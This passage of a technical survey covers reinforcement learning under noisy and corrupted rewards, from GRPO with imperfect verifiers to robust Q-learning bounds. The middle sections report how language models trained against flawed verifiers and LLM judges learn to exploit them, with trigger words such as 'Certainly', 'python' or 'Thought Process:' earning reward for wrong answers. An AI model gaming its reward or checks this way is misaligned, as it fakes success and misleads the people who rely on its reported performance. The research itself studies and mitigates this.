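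| Experiment | Model and test | FP | FN | J | Clean | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 20.8 | 18.6 |
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 20.8 | 16.0 |
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 20.8 | 14.6 |
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 20.8 | 13.4 |
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 20.8 | 0.16 |
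| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 75.85 | 72.02 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 52.76 | 52.56 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 52.24 | 24.87 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 74.33 | 62.21 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 65.69 | 34.98 |

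Rad and colleagues trained on 10,239 programming problems without a KL penalty, using five random seeds for each setting. The model started at about 12.8%, so it improved at every positive J, barely moved at J = 0 and collapsed at J = −0.1. This supports the predicted threshold. However, the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the results do not show that noisy training eventually reaches the same accuracy. The collapse was also much faster than expected at J = −0.1. Rad and colleagues think that responses over the length limit may have contributed, because the software gave them zero reward, which lowered J further.

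Of the two runs at J = 0.3, the one whose verifier made only false positives did worse, even though that verifier should allow the faster 1/t² decline. Rad and colleagues present the result as support for their decay rates, but those rates apply only when b is near 0, and this model was wrong most of the time. At b = 0.87, their equation makes learning about 2.3 times faster with the false negatives than with the false positives. With only false negatives, an accepted response is rare and always correct, so it gets a large advantage. The order reverses once the model answers correctly more than half the time.

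J predicts final accuracy poorly in the mathematics results. El Mansouri and colleagues used the same test and flip rates for two models, and Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points while Qwen3-4B lost 27.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, found that training with noisy rewards also lowered scores outside the training task. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics with FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.2, which gives a J of 0.7. Its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 43.9% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from 60.7% to 50.0% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Both scores stayed about the same when the model was trained with clean rewards.

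### Why a positive J can still go badly

Limited training time and the KL penalty explain some of these losses, but other parts of the training setup matter too. Gupta and Joshi point out that El Mansouri and colleagues trained without GRPO's usual clipping, and that restoring it in a short run raised the noisy score by about 6 points.

Another likely cause of the loss of general ability that Cai and colleagues saw is the variance in the updates, which the theory averages away, although their experiment does not isolate the cause. Eight correct responses normally produce no update, but if each reward is flipped with probability 10%, there is a 57% chance that the rewards are not all equal. If only one response is rejected, its advantage is −2.65. Such updates point in random directions and cancel on average, but training takes finite steps, and each one changes parameters that the model also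 uses for other prompts and tasks.

Flipping all the rewards in a group creates no such updates, because rewards that were all equal stay equal. Plesner and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi summarise, compared group flips with individual flips on programming tasks. Flipping up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, whereas flipping 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The individual flips did more harm even though their J was higher, at 0.8 compared with 0.7 for the group flips.

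The variance is worst for prompts that the model rarely answers correctly. Suppose it is right 2% of the time and the verifier has the robot's error rates. The verifier then accepts 21% of responses, of which only about 7% are correct. That is still more than 2%, so the average update favours correct answers. But 85% of groups of eight contain no correct response, and most of those groups still produce an update.

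Lv and colleagues flipped rewards by question, which departs from the theory in another way. On a flipped question, the verifier rewards every wrong answer and rejects every correct one, so J is −1 there even when its average over all questions is positive. If each question had its own parameters, the model would learn the unflipped questions and unlearn the flipped ones. But Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% with 40% of questions flipped, so what it learned from the majority must have generalised. At 50% it learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, where the average J was 0.4. It may have generalised less well from the unflipped questions, but the reported results are not enough to establish the cause.

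### What noise correction recovers

Replacing r̃ with the surrogate reward (r̃ − FP)/J has no effect in standard GRPO. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant, and dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the factor 1/J, so the advantages are the same as with r̃. El Mansouri et al. and Cai et al. both identify this problem and solve it differently.

El Mansouri and colleagues estimate what the standard deviation would have been without errors. They take the variance of the surrogate rewards, subtract the part that the flips add, and divide by the square root of the result. With FP = 0.2 and FN = 0.1, Qwen3-0.6B scored 75.73% on GSM8K without correction, 77.88% with it and 78.38% with clean rewards. They also apply the surrogate to Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, and all their results in the table above come from this variant. In those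 results, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B from 62.21% to 68.31%, recovering about half of what it had lost, and Qwen3-4B from 24.87% to 31.58%, recovering about a quarter.

In Dr. GRPO, correcting with one pair of rates for all prompts multiplies every advantage by 1/J. Multiplying β by J and the learning rate by 1/J would produce the same update. The correction therefore restores the balance between reward and KL penalty that clean rewards would have given, but it also amplifies the random part of each update, which may be why so much of the loss remains. This does not explain why the corrected Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.04% with FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.2, above the 65.69% it reached with clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as a regulariser, but under their theory the two runs have the same average gradient, so the theory does not predict a gain.

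Cai and colleagues instead keep the corrected values out of the group standardisation. One of their methods uses the surrogate reward, and the other, the forward correction, weights each accepted response by FN and each rejected one by FN − 1. With the robot's rates these weights are 0.3 and −0.7, which average to 0 for correct responses and −0.5 for wrong ones, so the expected gradient points the same way as the clean one. The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. Changing that rate adds the same constant to every weight, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged but in practice affects the variance and the clipping. Both methods prevented the loss of general ability in Llama-3.2-3B, with ARC-Challenge scores of 73.8% and 74.2%.

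Outside such experiments, the error rates have to be estimated from data. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of GSM8K, altered numbers in half of the correct answers, and counted how often a reward model misjudged the altered and unaltered answers. One model, AceMath-7B-RM, had a false positive rate of 2.0% and a false negative rate of 39.2%. Correcting for these rates raised Llama-3.2-1B's score from 52.52% to 59.21% with Dr. GRPO. By their bound, with about 747 answers of each kind, the estimate of J is within 0.108 of its true value at 95% confidence. An error in J only rescales the updates, so moderate inaccuracy should do little harm. A more serious concern is that altered answers may not resemble a model's own mistakes, and the measured false positive rate would then be wrong for training.

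Some of the reported gains may also be within the variation between runs. With another reward model and standard GRPO, Qwen3-0.6B scored 76.47% without correction, 72.82% with the surrogate reward alone and 79.12% with both the surrogate reward and the variance adjustment. By El Mansouri and colleagues' own argument, the surrogate alone leaves the advantages unchanged, so the first two runs should have used the same updates. The 3.65-point difference between them therefore probably reflects chance, although El Mansouri and colleagues read it as confirmation that the adjustment is necessary. The full correction's gain over no correction was smaller, at 2.65 points.

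## Errors the policy can learn to trigger

Random errors have fixed rates, so a single value of J describes the verifier throughout training. Many real errors instead depend on the output. For example, a judge may approve any answer with a confident opening, and a checker may reject any answer in an unusual format. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error systematic when it depends on the prompt or the output. A policy can learn to produce or avoid whatever triggers these errors, so the error rates, and therefore J, change as the policy changes.

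The cleaning robot can learn to trigger an error by covering its camera, which then always reads 1. Suppose it initially covers the camera in 1% of episodes and splits the rest evenly between cleaning the room and cleaning half of it. The camera reads 1 in only 2.8% of failed episodes, and J is 0.97. But covering the camera earns the most reward, so training makes it more common. Once the robot covers the camera in 90% of episodes, the camera reads 1 in 96% of failed episodes, J is 0.04, and the true success rate has dropped from 64% to 6.5%.

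J stayed positive throughout, and it can't go below zero here because the camera never rejects a success. The earlier result, that wrong outputs die out whenever J is positive, assumed that all wrong outputs earn the same average reward. Without that assumption, a policy can raise its observed reward by switching to a kind of failure that the verifier accepts.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

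To plant errors and still measure true accuracy, Egashira and colleagues needed a task with an exact checker. They chose sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. In separate runs, the verifier made one of these errors:

- It flipped 20% or 50% of its verdicts at random, either on wrong answers or on correct ones.
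- It rejected correct answers that contained a common marker for displayed formulas, or that were in English.
- It accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the true value.
- It accepted any response that contained a chosen word.

The table gives accuracy in percent on 500 new questions, averaged over 16 attempts at each.

| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
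| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers with the formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

With random errors and systematic false negatives, accuracy mostly lagged behind the clean run and then largely caught up. With the formula marker, the model first stopped using the marker and then learned as usual. The verifier that rejected English answers had a J close to 0 at the start, because it rejected nearly every correct answer, but even it only caused a longer delay. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive words that got its answers past the language detector. The model can recover this way only if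 the verifier accepts some other kind of answer, so it learns nothing in a subject area where the verifier rejects everything.

Systematic false positives did more damage. When the verifier accepted near misses, the false positive rate reached almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every response in a group then passed, so the advantages were zero and accuracy plateaued. The "Certainly" runs also plateaued, with responses that began with that word and continued with mostly correct reasoning. Qwen still solved 90.0% of questions at least once in 16 attempts, against 91.0% after clean training, so it had become less reliable but had kept the ability to solve them. How much Qwen gained from training is less clear, because the untrained model already scored 53.3% when sampled less randomly, at a lower temperature.

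With "python", accuracy collapsed. The model learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result, and solved only 4.0% of questions even with 16 attempts.

The same outcomes appeared with three random seeds, two other variants of GRPO and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Not all of them held for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. It never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect, but accepting near misses made it collapse at all but the strictest threshold.

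### What separates a plateau from a collapse

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with what they call conditional advantage. This is the average advantage of all outputs that contain a trigger, computed under the exact checker. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger are correct more often than average.

A simplified policy shows why this matters. Suppose that, for one prompt, a fraction f of responses contain the trigger. These are correct with probability a₁, and the others with probability a₀. The conditional advantage is then (1−f)(a₁−a₀)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards. But the verifier accepts every response with the trigger, so the gradient of observed reward with respect to the log-odds of using it is

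f(1−f) · (1 − a₀)

This is positive as long as the other responses are sometimes wrong, so the policy uses the trigger more often whether or not it is associated with correct answers. Accuracy moves towards a₁. Training on this reward then doesn't favour a higher a₁, because correct and wrong responses with the trigger earn the same reward. Accuracy plateaus if a₁ is above a₀ and collapses if a₁ is close to zero.

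The factor f makes a rare trigger spread slowly. In the meantime the model may learn the task, which raises a₀ and removes most of the incentive. The starting frequency should therefore matter as well, and Egashira and colleagues tested both factors using three-word phrases as triggers. They estimated each phrase's frequency and conditional advantage from 10,240 responses by the untrained model, then trained one model per phrase on about 60 phrases. They describe four of these runs in detail:

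| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Starting frequency | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. In the "reason step by" run, the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage disappeared and did no harm, while phrases with a positive one led to plateaus even when they were fairly rare.

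Gupta and Joshi reduce this to a single predictor, the conditional advantage multiplied by the starting frequency. Egashira and colleagues don't multiply the two, and the product is only a rough guide to the outcome. It is −0.017 for "reason step by" and −0.008 for "let me verify". These phrases had the worst and best outcomes, yet their products differ only by a factor of about two. The two phrases with positive products had outcomes in between. The sign of the advantage and the starting frequency therefore need to be considered separately.

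Both quantities also leave out how reliably the trigger works. When "python" made the verifier accept a wrong answer only 50% of the time, the models stopped exploiting it and training was close to normal. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that is too low, but conditional advantage uses the true reward and doesn't depend on how often the verifier errs. The simplified policy points to another explanation. If responses with the trigger are never correct, they earn 0.5 on average at this reliability, which is more than ordinary responses earn at 20% accuracy but less than they earn once accuracy passes 50%. At 80% reliability, Qwen began to collapse and then partly recovered after about step 100. In that run, a correct response with the trigger still earned more than a wrong one, so training still favoured correct answers to some extent.

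The verifier's initial error rate does not show whether the policy can learn to trigger those errors. In one test, Egashira and colleagues accepted wrong answers close to the true value, but only on one side of it. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed and so lowered the initial false positive rate, but final accuracy was worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided error taught the models to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

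With the exact checker used on one step in ten, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most of these runs, the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring reward errors. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them. An extended version has about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 problems with either the original or the extended tests as the reward, using five seeds for each and training for 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the main comparison and a maximum acceptable loss of 1.5 percentage points on held-out problems.

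The original tests gave 8.37 points more training reward. The models trained on them were only 0.20 points behind on 292 held-out problems scored with extended tests. The 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, well inside the margin. However, training improved the models by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, so a loss of 0.75 would be about a third of the gain. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 apparent false positives and confirmed 48% as wrong programs. Many of the others came from faults in the extended tests.

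The policy had an opportunity to exploit the tests. In about 12% of the groups with any passing response, every passing response was a false positive, so only incorrect programs had a positive advantage. Yet the share of false positives among rewarded responses did not grow measurably, and it did not grow over 800 steps in two other model families either, although the experiment could have missed a moderate rise in one of them. The untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that the tests rewarded existing mistakes and that training did not teach the models to make more of them.

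These errors are systematic by Egashira and colleagues' definition, since the same wrong program passes every time. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two studies by asking whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. "Certainly" worked on every question, so each success reinforced a response that was also rewarded on all the others. A wrong program that passes the tests for one MBPP problem is unlikely to pass those for another, so the model would have to learn a separate mistake for each problem. A larger model, or one trained longer on the same problems, might learn them.

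Two other results in Gupta and Joshi's survey fit this explanation. Helff and colleagues trained models to find general rules in logic puzzles, using a checker that tested only whether the predicted labels were right. A model could pass any puzzle by listing the labels one by one, and from about step 250 the observed reward diverged from the true reward. Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers, which creates a different error for each question. Accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of answers were replaced and by 9.8 points when all were. Errors that a model can't exploit with a general trick can still do harm, but the harm grows gradually with their number.

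Zhang also tested a low-compute way to locate such errors in advance. The method samples 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and runs both sets of tests on them. The results predicted well which problems would later give false rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80, but they did not reliably predict whether training with the original tests would harm performance. On held-out problems flagged as leaky, such training did 1.6 points worse in one model family and 1.4 points better in another.

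### Flaws in language-model judges

When the verifier is itself a language model, its flaws often work on every prompt. Gupta and Joshi describe several training runs in which a policy found one:

- In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Zhao and colleagues, the judge tended to approve phrases that typically introduce reasoning. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:".
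- Li and colleagues used a judge that answered yes or no. On MATH, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly to empty responses, and the habit was fixed within about 170 steps.
- Yuzhen Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a judge that writes out its verdict. Observed reward separated from true reward near step 450. A judge that only outputs a classification was not exploited.

Li and colleagues did ten runs with the same task and judge, and only half collapsed. The judge's initial error rate therefore could not predict which runs would collapse. Whether the policy found the judge's flaw early enough seems to have depended on chance.

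How quickly a policy finds a flaw also depends on how closely the flaw relates to the task. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted eight biases in a judge. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and took longer to find the less relevant ones.

Retraining the judge fixes known flaws. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their judges on inputs the judges had wrongly accepted, which prevented all eight collapses they had seen across two datasets. A new search still found inputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

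### Which outputs gain probability

These experiments raise a more general question: given a particular reward error, will training move towards it? Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, answer it for a simple policy. There is one prompt and a finite set of outputs. Each output y has a fixed feature vector φ(y) and a score ⟨φ(y), θ⟩, and its probability π(y) is proportional to the exponential of its score. Training follows the exact gradient of the average observed reward V in infinitely small steps. Their first proposition gives the speed at which a score changes:

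π(y) · A(y) · ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ over z ≠ y of π(z) · A(z) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

where A(y) = r̃(y) − V is the advantage. The first term is the output's effect on itself, and the sum is the effect of outputs with similar or opposed features.

V never decreases during training, so an output whose observed reward is below the starting average always has a negative advantage, which lowers its own score. It can gain probability only if it shares features with outputs that do well. Errors that leave an output below the starting average are therefore usually benign, unless that output is the best one. This fits the mild effect of false negatives above, where other correct responses remained available. A keyword may also spread through the sum, because rewarding one response that contains it raises the scores of similar responses.

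The second proposition covers errors on outputs that are unlikely at the start. Suppose r̃ and r* differ only on a set of outputs, by at most Δ, and let B be the length of the longest feature vector. If the set's starting probability is at most

2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T))

then up to time T, the policies trained on r̃ and on r* never differ by more than ε in the probability they give to any set of outputs. The exponential makes this guarantee short-lived. With B = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the starting probability may be at most about 9 in ten million for T = 1 and 4 in a hundred billion for T = 2. A long run can thus still find a rare flaw.

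The main theorem shows that an error can even help. Suppose the best output has reward 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and a bad one has −1, and the policy initially chooses them with probabilities of 1%, 92% and 7%. The average reward is 0.676, so the advantages are 0.324 for the best output and 0.124 for the mediocre one. If the feature vectors are orthogonal and of length 1, each output's score changes at a rate of π(y)·A(y), which is 0.003 for the best output and 0.114 for the mediocre one. The mediocre output's score rises 35 times as fast, so the probability of the best output falls. Once the policy is almost certain to choose the mediocre output, the gradient nearly vanishes and training stalls.

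If the observed reward wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, only the best output has a positive advantage, and its probability, initially p, rises from the start. Shang and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the rewards and starting probabilities, reaching near-optimal intended reward takes at least on the order of p^(−14/13) time with the correct reward and at most on the order of 1/p with the wrong one. The ratio between these bounds grows without limit as p goes to zero, but slowly. Ignoring constants, it is only about 2.9 when p is one in a million. The actual ratio may be larger, since the first bound is only a minimum.

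Swapping the two rewards gives a harmful version of the same effect. An observed reward that overrates a common bad output can delay learning for just as long, even if the best output still has the highest observed reward. The effects of the different errors are:

| Reward error | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A bad output earns more than the best one | | Harmful: training may settle on it |
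| A bad output earns a mediocre reward | It starts out more likely than the best one | Harmful: training may stall near it |
| An output's incorrect reward is below the starting average | It is not the best output | Usually benign |
| A very unlikely output gets an incorrect reward | Training is short enough | Benign |
| A mediocre output earns a low reward | It starts out more likely than the best one | Beneficial: avoids a stall |

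The stalling result depends on how the features of the best and mediocre outputs relate. If they are opposed, the stall lasts longer and the policy may never reach the best output. If they are very similar, making the mediocre output more likely also makes the best one more likely, and rewarding the mediocre output may even be necessary.

The theory simplifies real training, in which models share parameters across many prompts, their features change, and they learn from sampled responses. Shang and colleagues also analyse the plain policy gradient, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Gupta and Joshi note that no theory yet describes exploitable errors under GRPO-style updates.

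Some of the predictions carry over to real models. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two formatting instructions at once. They used either partial credit (0.5 for each instruction followed) or an all-or-nothing reward (1 only for following both). When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model could end up learning only that one with partial credit, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some exceptions, partial credit worked despite unequal difficulty and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

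They also used the theory to predict which of 13 reward models would train the best policy. The usual measure counts how often a reward model ranks a better output above a worse one. Their version ignores mistakes in which the worse output still scores below the policy's average, because such an output should not gain probability. It usually predicted the training results better, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

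## Rewards changed by an adversary

The reward errors discussed so far follow fixed rules, even when a policy can learn to exploit them. Errors caused by fake users of a recommendation system or fraudulent ad clicks may follow no fixed rule. To cover these cases, theorists assume an adversary who knows the task, watches the learner, and picks false rewards to do as much harm as possible. A guarantee then requires a limit on how much the adversary can change, and there are two standard limits.

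In the contamination model, each observed reward is genuine with probability 1−ε and is otherwise any number the adversary chooses. The corruption probability ε must be below one half. In a stricter version, the adversary also chooses which samples to change, but at no point can it have changed more than a fraction ε of the samples so far.

In the budget model, learning lasts T episodes and the adversary can change the rewards by a total of at most C. In some papers C is the number of corrupted episodes, and in others it is the sum of the sizes of the changes. Rewards stay within a known range, but the adversary may use the whole budget at the start, when the learner has the least data.

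A verifier that flips 10% of its verdicts at random fits the contamination model with ε = 0.1. An adversary with the same ε can do more harm because it can change its behaviour over time and choose the most damaging errors. A systematic error is more predictable than an adversary, but it can affect every sample of an action, and both limits are meant to rule that out.

### How a few false rewards mislead Q-learning

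Q-learning averages the rewards it receives, so even a rare false reward can shift the average by any amount if it is large enough. Suppose an adversary replaces 1% of the readings after a full clean with −100. The average falls from 0.8 to 0.99 · 0.8 − 1 = −0.208, and the robot learns to clean half the room instead.

Maity and Mitra prove in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024) that the error corrupted rewards cause in Q-learning has no upper limit. In their example, two actions lead to equally good futures, but one gives a reward of d and the other −d. With d = 1, changing 1% of the better action's rewards to −299 and 1% of the worse action's to +299 makes their average rewards −2 and +2. Q-learning still converges with probability 1, but to the wrong Q-values, and larger false rewards increase the error.

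If the designer knows that genuine rewards lie between 0 and 1, clipping the readings to that range solves most of the problem. Corruption can then move an average by at most ε, and the adversary would have to change about 23% of the readings to reverse the robot's ranking of its two useful actions. If the designer doesn't know the range, clipping can cut off genuine rewards and shift their mean, as it does when rewards are heavy-tailed.

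### Replacing the average with a robust estimate

For that harder case, Maity and Mitra assume only that genuine rewards have finite variance. Their algorithm stores every past reward for each state and action, and makes each update in four steps:

1. It splits the stored rewards into two halves and uses the first half to set a lower and an upper cut-off. With ε = 1% and plenty of data, the lowest 8% and the highest 8% fall outside them.
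2. It moves any reward in the second half that lies outside the cut-offs to the nearer one, and averages the results. This is a trimmed mean.
3. If the trimmed mean is implausibly large, it reduces it to a threshold.
4. It makes the usual Q-learning update with this estimate in place of the latest reward.

The threshold is needed because the trimmed mean is accurate only with high probability, and a single inaccurate estimate could put a huge number into the table. Once there is enough data, the threshold almost never takes effect.

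Let r̄ be the largest size of a genuine reward. In the simplest setting, a simulator supplies a sample for every state and action in each of T rounds. If ε is below 1/16, then with high probability every Q-value is within

(starting error)/T + r̄/((1−γ)^(5/2) · √T) + r̄√ε/(1−γ)

of its correct value, ignoring constants and logarithms. A similar bound holds for unbounded rewards, with their scale in place of r̄. The middle term is the ordinary cost of learning from samples. It corresponds to a number of rounds that grows with the fifth power of the effective horizon, compared with the fourth power in the best bound for ordinary Q-learning. The last term doesn't depend on how large the false rewards are, but it doesn't shrink with more data either.

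The square root arises because, when rewards have standard deviation σ, tail outcomes with total probability ε can shift the mean by up to about σ√ε. An estimator that discounts rare extremes may therefore misestimate the mean by that much. This error enters every target, and the Bellman equation multiplies it by up to 1/(1−γ).

This leftover error can be large. With γ = 0.9, mean rewards between 0 and 1, σ = 1 and ε = 1%, each Q-value may be off by 1, again ignoring constants. The policy that follows those Q-values could lose up to 20, but no policy can earn more than 10, so the bound guarantees nothing about it. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 would require ε to be at most 1 in 40,000. These are worst-case figures, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

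### Why some error always remains

A better algorithm cannot remove the leftover term. Maity and Mitra (2026) prove in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* that for any method there is a task on which the error is at least a constant times σ√ε/(1−γ), with probability at least 1/4. This holds however much data the learner has.

The proof uses two tasks that look identical to the learner after corruption. In a simple example, the true reward in one task is always 0, and the adversary replaces 1% of the samples with 10. In the other, the true reward is 10 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, and the adversary's replacements follow the same distribution. The learner sees the same distribution of rewards in both tasks, but the true means are 0 and 0.1. If the state always leads back to itself and γ = 0.99, the correct values are 0 and 10, so any estimate is wrong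 by at least 5 in one of the tasks.

The argument depends on uncorrupted rewards being noisy. If the learner knows that the uncorrupted reward for a given state and action is always the same number, it can take the median of the rewards it has observed for that pair. More than half of them are eventually correct, so the median is then exact and the leftover term disappears.

### From a simulator to a single run

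A real learner sees only one state-action pair at a time, and sees some pairs rarely. The 2026 paper covers this case by setting all estimated rewards to 0 until the learner has probably visited every pair often enough. Successive samples from a single run are also correlated, so the algorithm uses only every τ-th sample, where τ is roughly the number of steps until the current state barely depends on the starting state. This multiplies the ordinary sampling error by about √τ but does not increase the leftover term.

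The threshold can grow with time until it is high enough, so the designer doesn't need to know the scale of the rewards. But the algorithm needs the value of τ, the share of time λ that the learner spends on its least-visited state-action pair, and an upper bound on ε. The leftover term in the bound becomes σ√ε/(λ(1−γ)). If the rarest pair accounts for 1% of the steps, this term is a hundred times larger than with a simulator. The lower bound has no factor of 1/λ, so the two bounds did not settle whether rare visits make corruption worse.

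*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) gives an algorithm that removes the factor 1/λ from the leftover term. The algorithm keeps the Q-table fixed while it collects a batch of data, then updates every entry once. With γ = 0.9 and a million steps, it makes only 277 updates, each based on thousands of steps. When only rewards are corrupted, the leftover term matches the lower bound.

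The same algorithm tolerates false reports of the next state, which would otherwise corrupt the estimate of future reward. If these occur with probability ε_s and false rewards with probability ε_r, the leftover error is of the order of the larger of

ε_s/(1−γ)² and √ε_r/(1−γ)

for rewards on a scale of 1. There is no square root over ε_s because the values in the table have a known limit, so clipping works. The horizon matters more, however. At γ = 0.99 with both rates at 1%, the terms are 100 for states and 10 for rewards, and 100 is already the highest possible return when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

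In simulations on a grid with 100 states, an adversary replaced up to 1% of rewards with −1,000,000 and a similar share of next states with random ones. Ordinary Q-learning made very large errors, while the batch algorithm settled near the correct values. The discount factor was only 0.5, so the experiment provides little evidence about long tasks. The proof also assumes independently drawn states, although Maity and Mitra expect it to extend to a single run. The main limitation is that the adversary chooses what to insert but not when. If it could choose when, it could use its whole 1% allowance on a state-action pair that makes up 1% of the data, and corrupt every sample of that pair.

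### Why optimistic exploration is fragile

The budget model measures how much intended return the learner loses while it explores. Many efficient algorithms explore optimistically, adding a bonus for uncertainty to each action's estimated value and choosing the action with the highest total. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues note in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) that an adversary can easily manipulate such algorithms.

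Suppose the robot chooses between cleaning the room and cleaning half of it, using a standard bonus of √(2 ln t / n) for an action tried n times in t episodes. The adversary changes every reading after a full clean to 0. The robot then tries the full clean only about 62 times in 10,000 episodes and cleans half the room in the rest. Its regret is about 2,980, but the adversary uses a budget of only about 50, because it lowers an average reading of 0.8 to 0 in just 62 episodes.

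If the learner knows C, it can add C/n to the bonus, because an adversary with budget C can shift an average over n tries by at most C/n. An action worse than the best by g then gets about C/g extra tries. Each extra try adds g to the regret, so the extra regret is of order C. Some regret of this order is unavoidable, because the adversary can make the first C episodes uninformative.

### Learning without knowing the budget

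When C is unknown, one approach starts from action elimination, in which the learner samples all plausible actions equally often and drops one only when the data show that it is worse than another. This works well for single decisions, but Lykouris and colleagues prove that simple elimination can have regret exponential in the length of an episode. For example, if reaching a good state takes 20 correct choices in a row, each between two actions, a learner choosing at random reaches it about once in a million episodes.

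Their algorithm combines elimination with optimism. It runs several learners in parallel, and each one receives about half as much data as the one before. If C episodes are corrupted, a learner that receives a fraction 1/C of all episodes sees about one corrupted episode on average. This learner learns slowly, but it can restrict the actions available to the faster learners, which remain optimistic within those limits. The algorithm sometimes switches from a faster learner to a slower one partway through an episode, so that the slower learner also gathers data on the states the faster one reaches.

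Permanently eliminating a policy is risky if the evidence against it was false. In *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021) therefore present an algorithm that keeps testing every policy, but tests those that look worse less often. The testing periods grow longer, so a good policy can recover from early corruption. The algorithm is too slow to run on large problems.

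Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, treat the unknown budget as a choice between models. They run copies of an algorithm designed for a known budget, each with a different guess. The guesses start near √T, because the regret is of order √T even without corruption, and then double. For T = 10,000, they are roughly 100, 200, 400 and so on.

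The copy with the smallest guess handles about half the episodes, the next a quarter, and so on. Each copy faces only its share of the corruption, so robustness adds about the same amount to each copy's regret. If a copy with a small guess collects less reward than one with a larger guess, by more than chance and their guarantees allow, the smallest guess must be too low. The algorithm then drops that guess and restarts with the rest. The regret is of order √T + C, up to logarithms and factors for the size of the task, and Wei and colleagues report that this matches a known lower bound.

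The table compares the three bounds for T = 10,000, keeping only T and C. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so regret cannot exceed 10,000. Lykouris and colleagues count corrupted episodes, while the other two papers measure the size of the changes.

| Source | Regret bound | C = 50 | C = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | (1+C)√T + C² | 7,600 | over 25 million |
| Chen, Du and Jamieson | √T + C² | 2,600 | over 25 million |
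| Wei and colleagues | √T + C | 150 | 5,100 |

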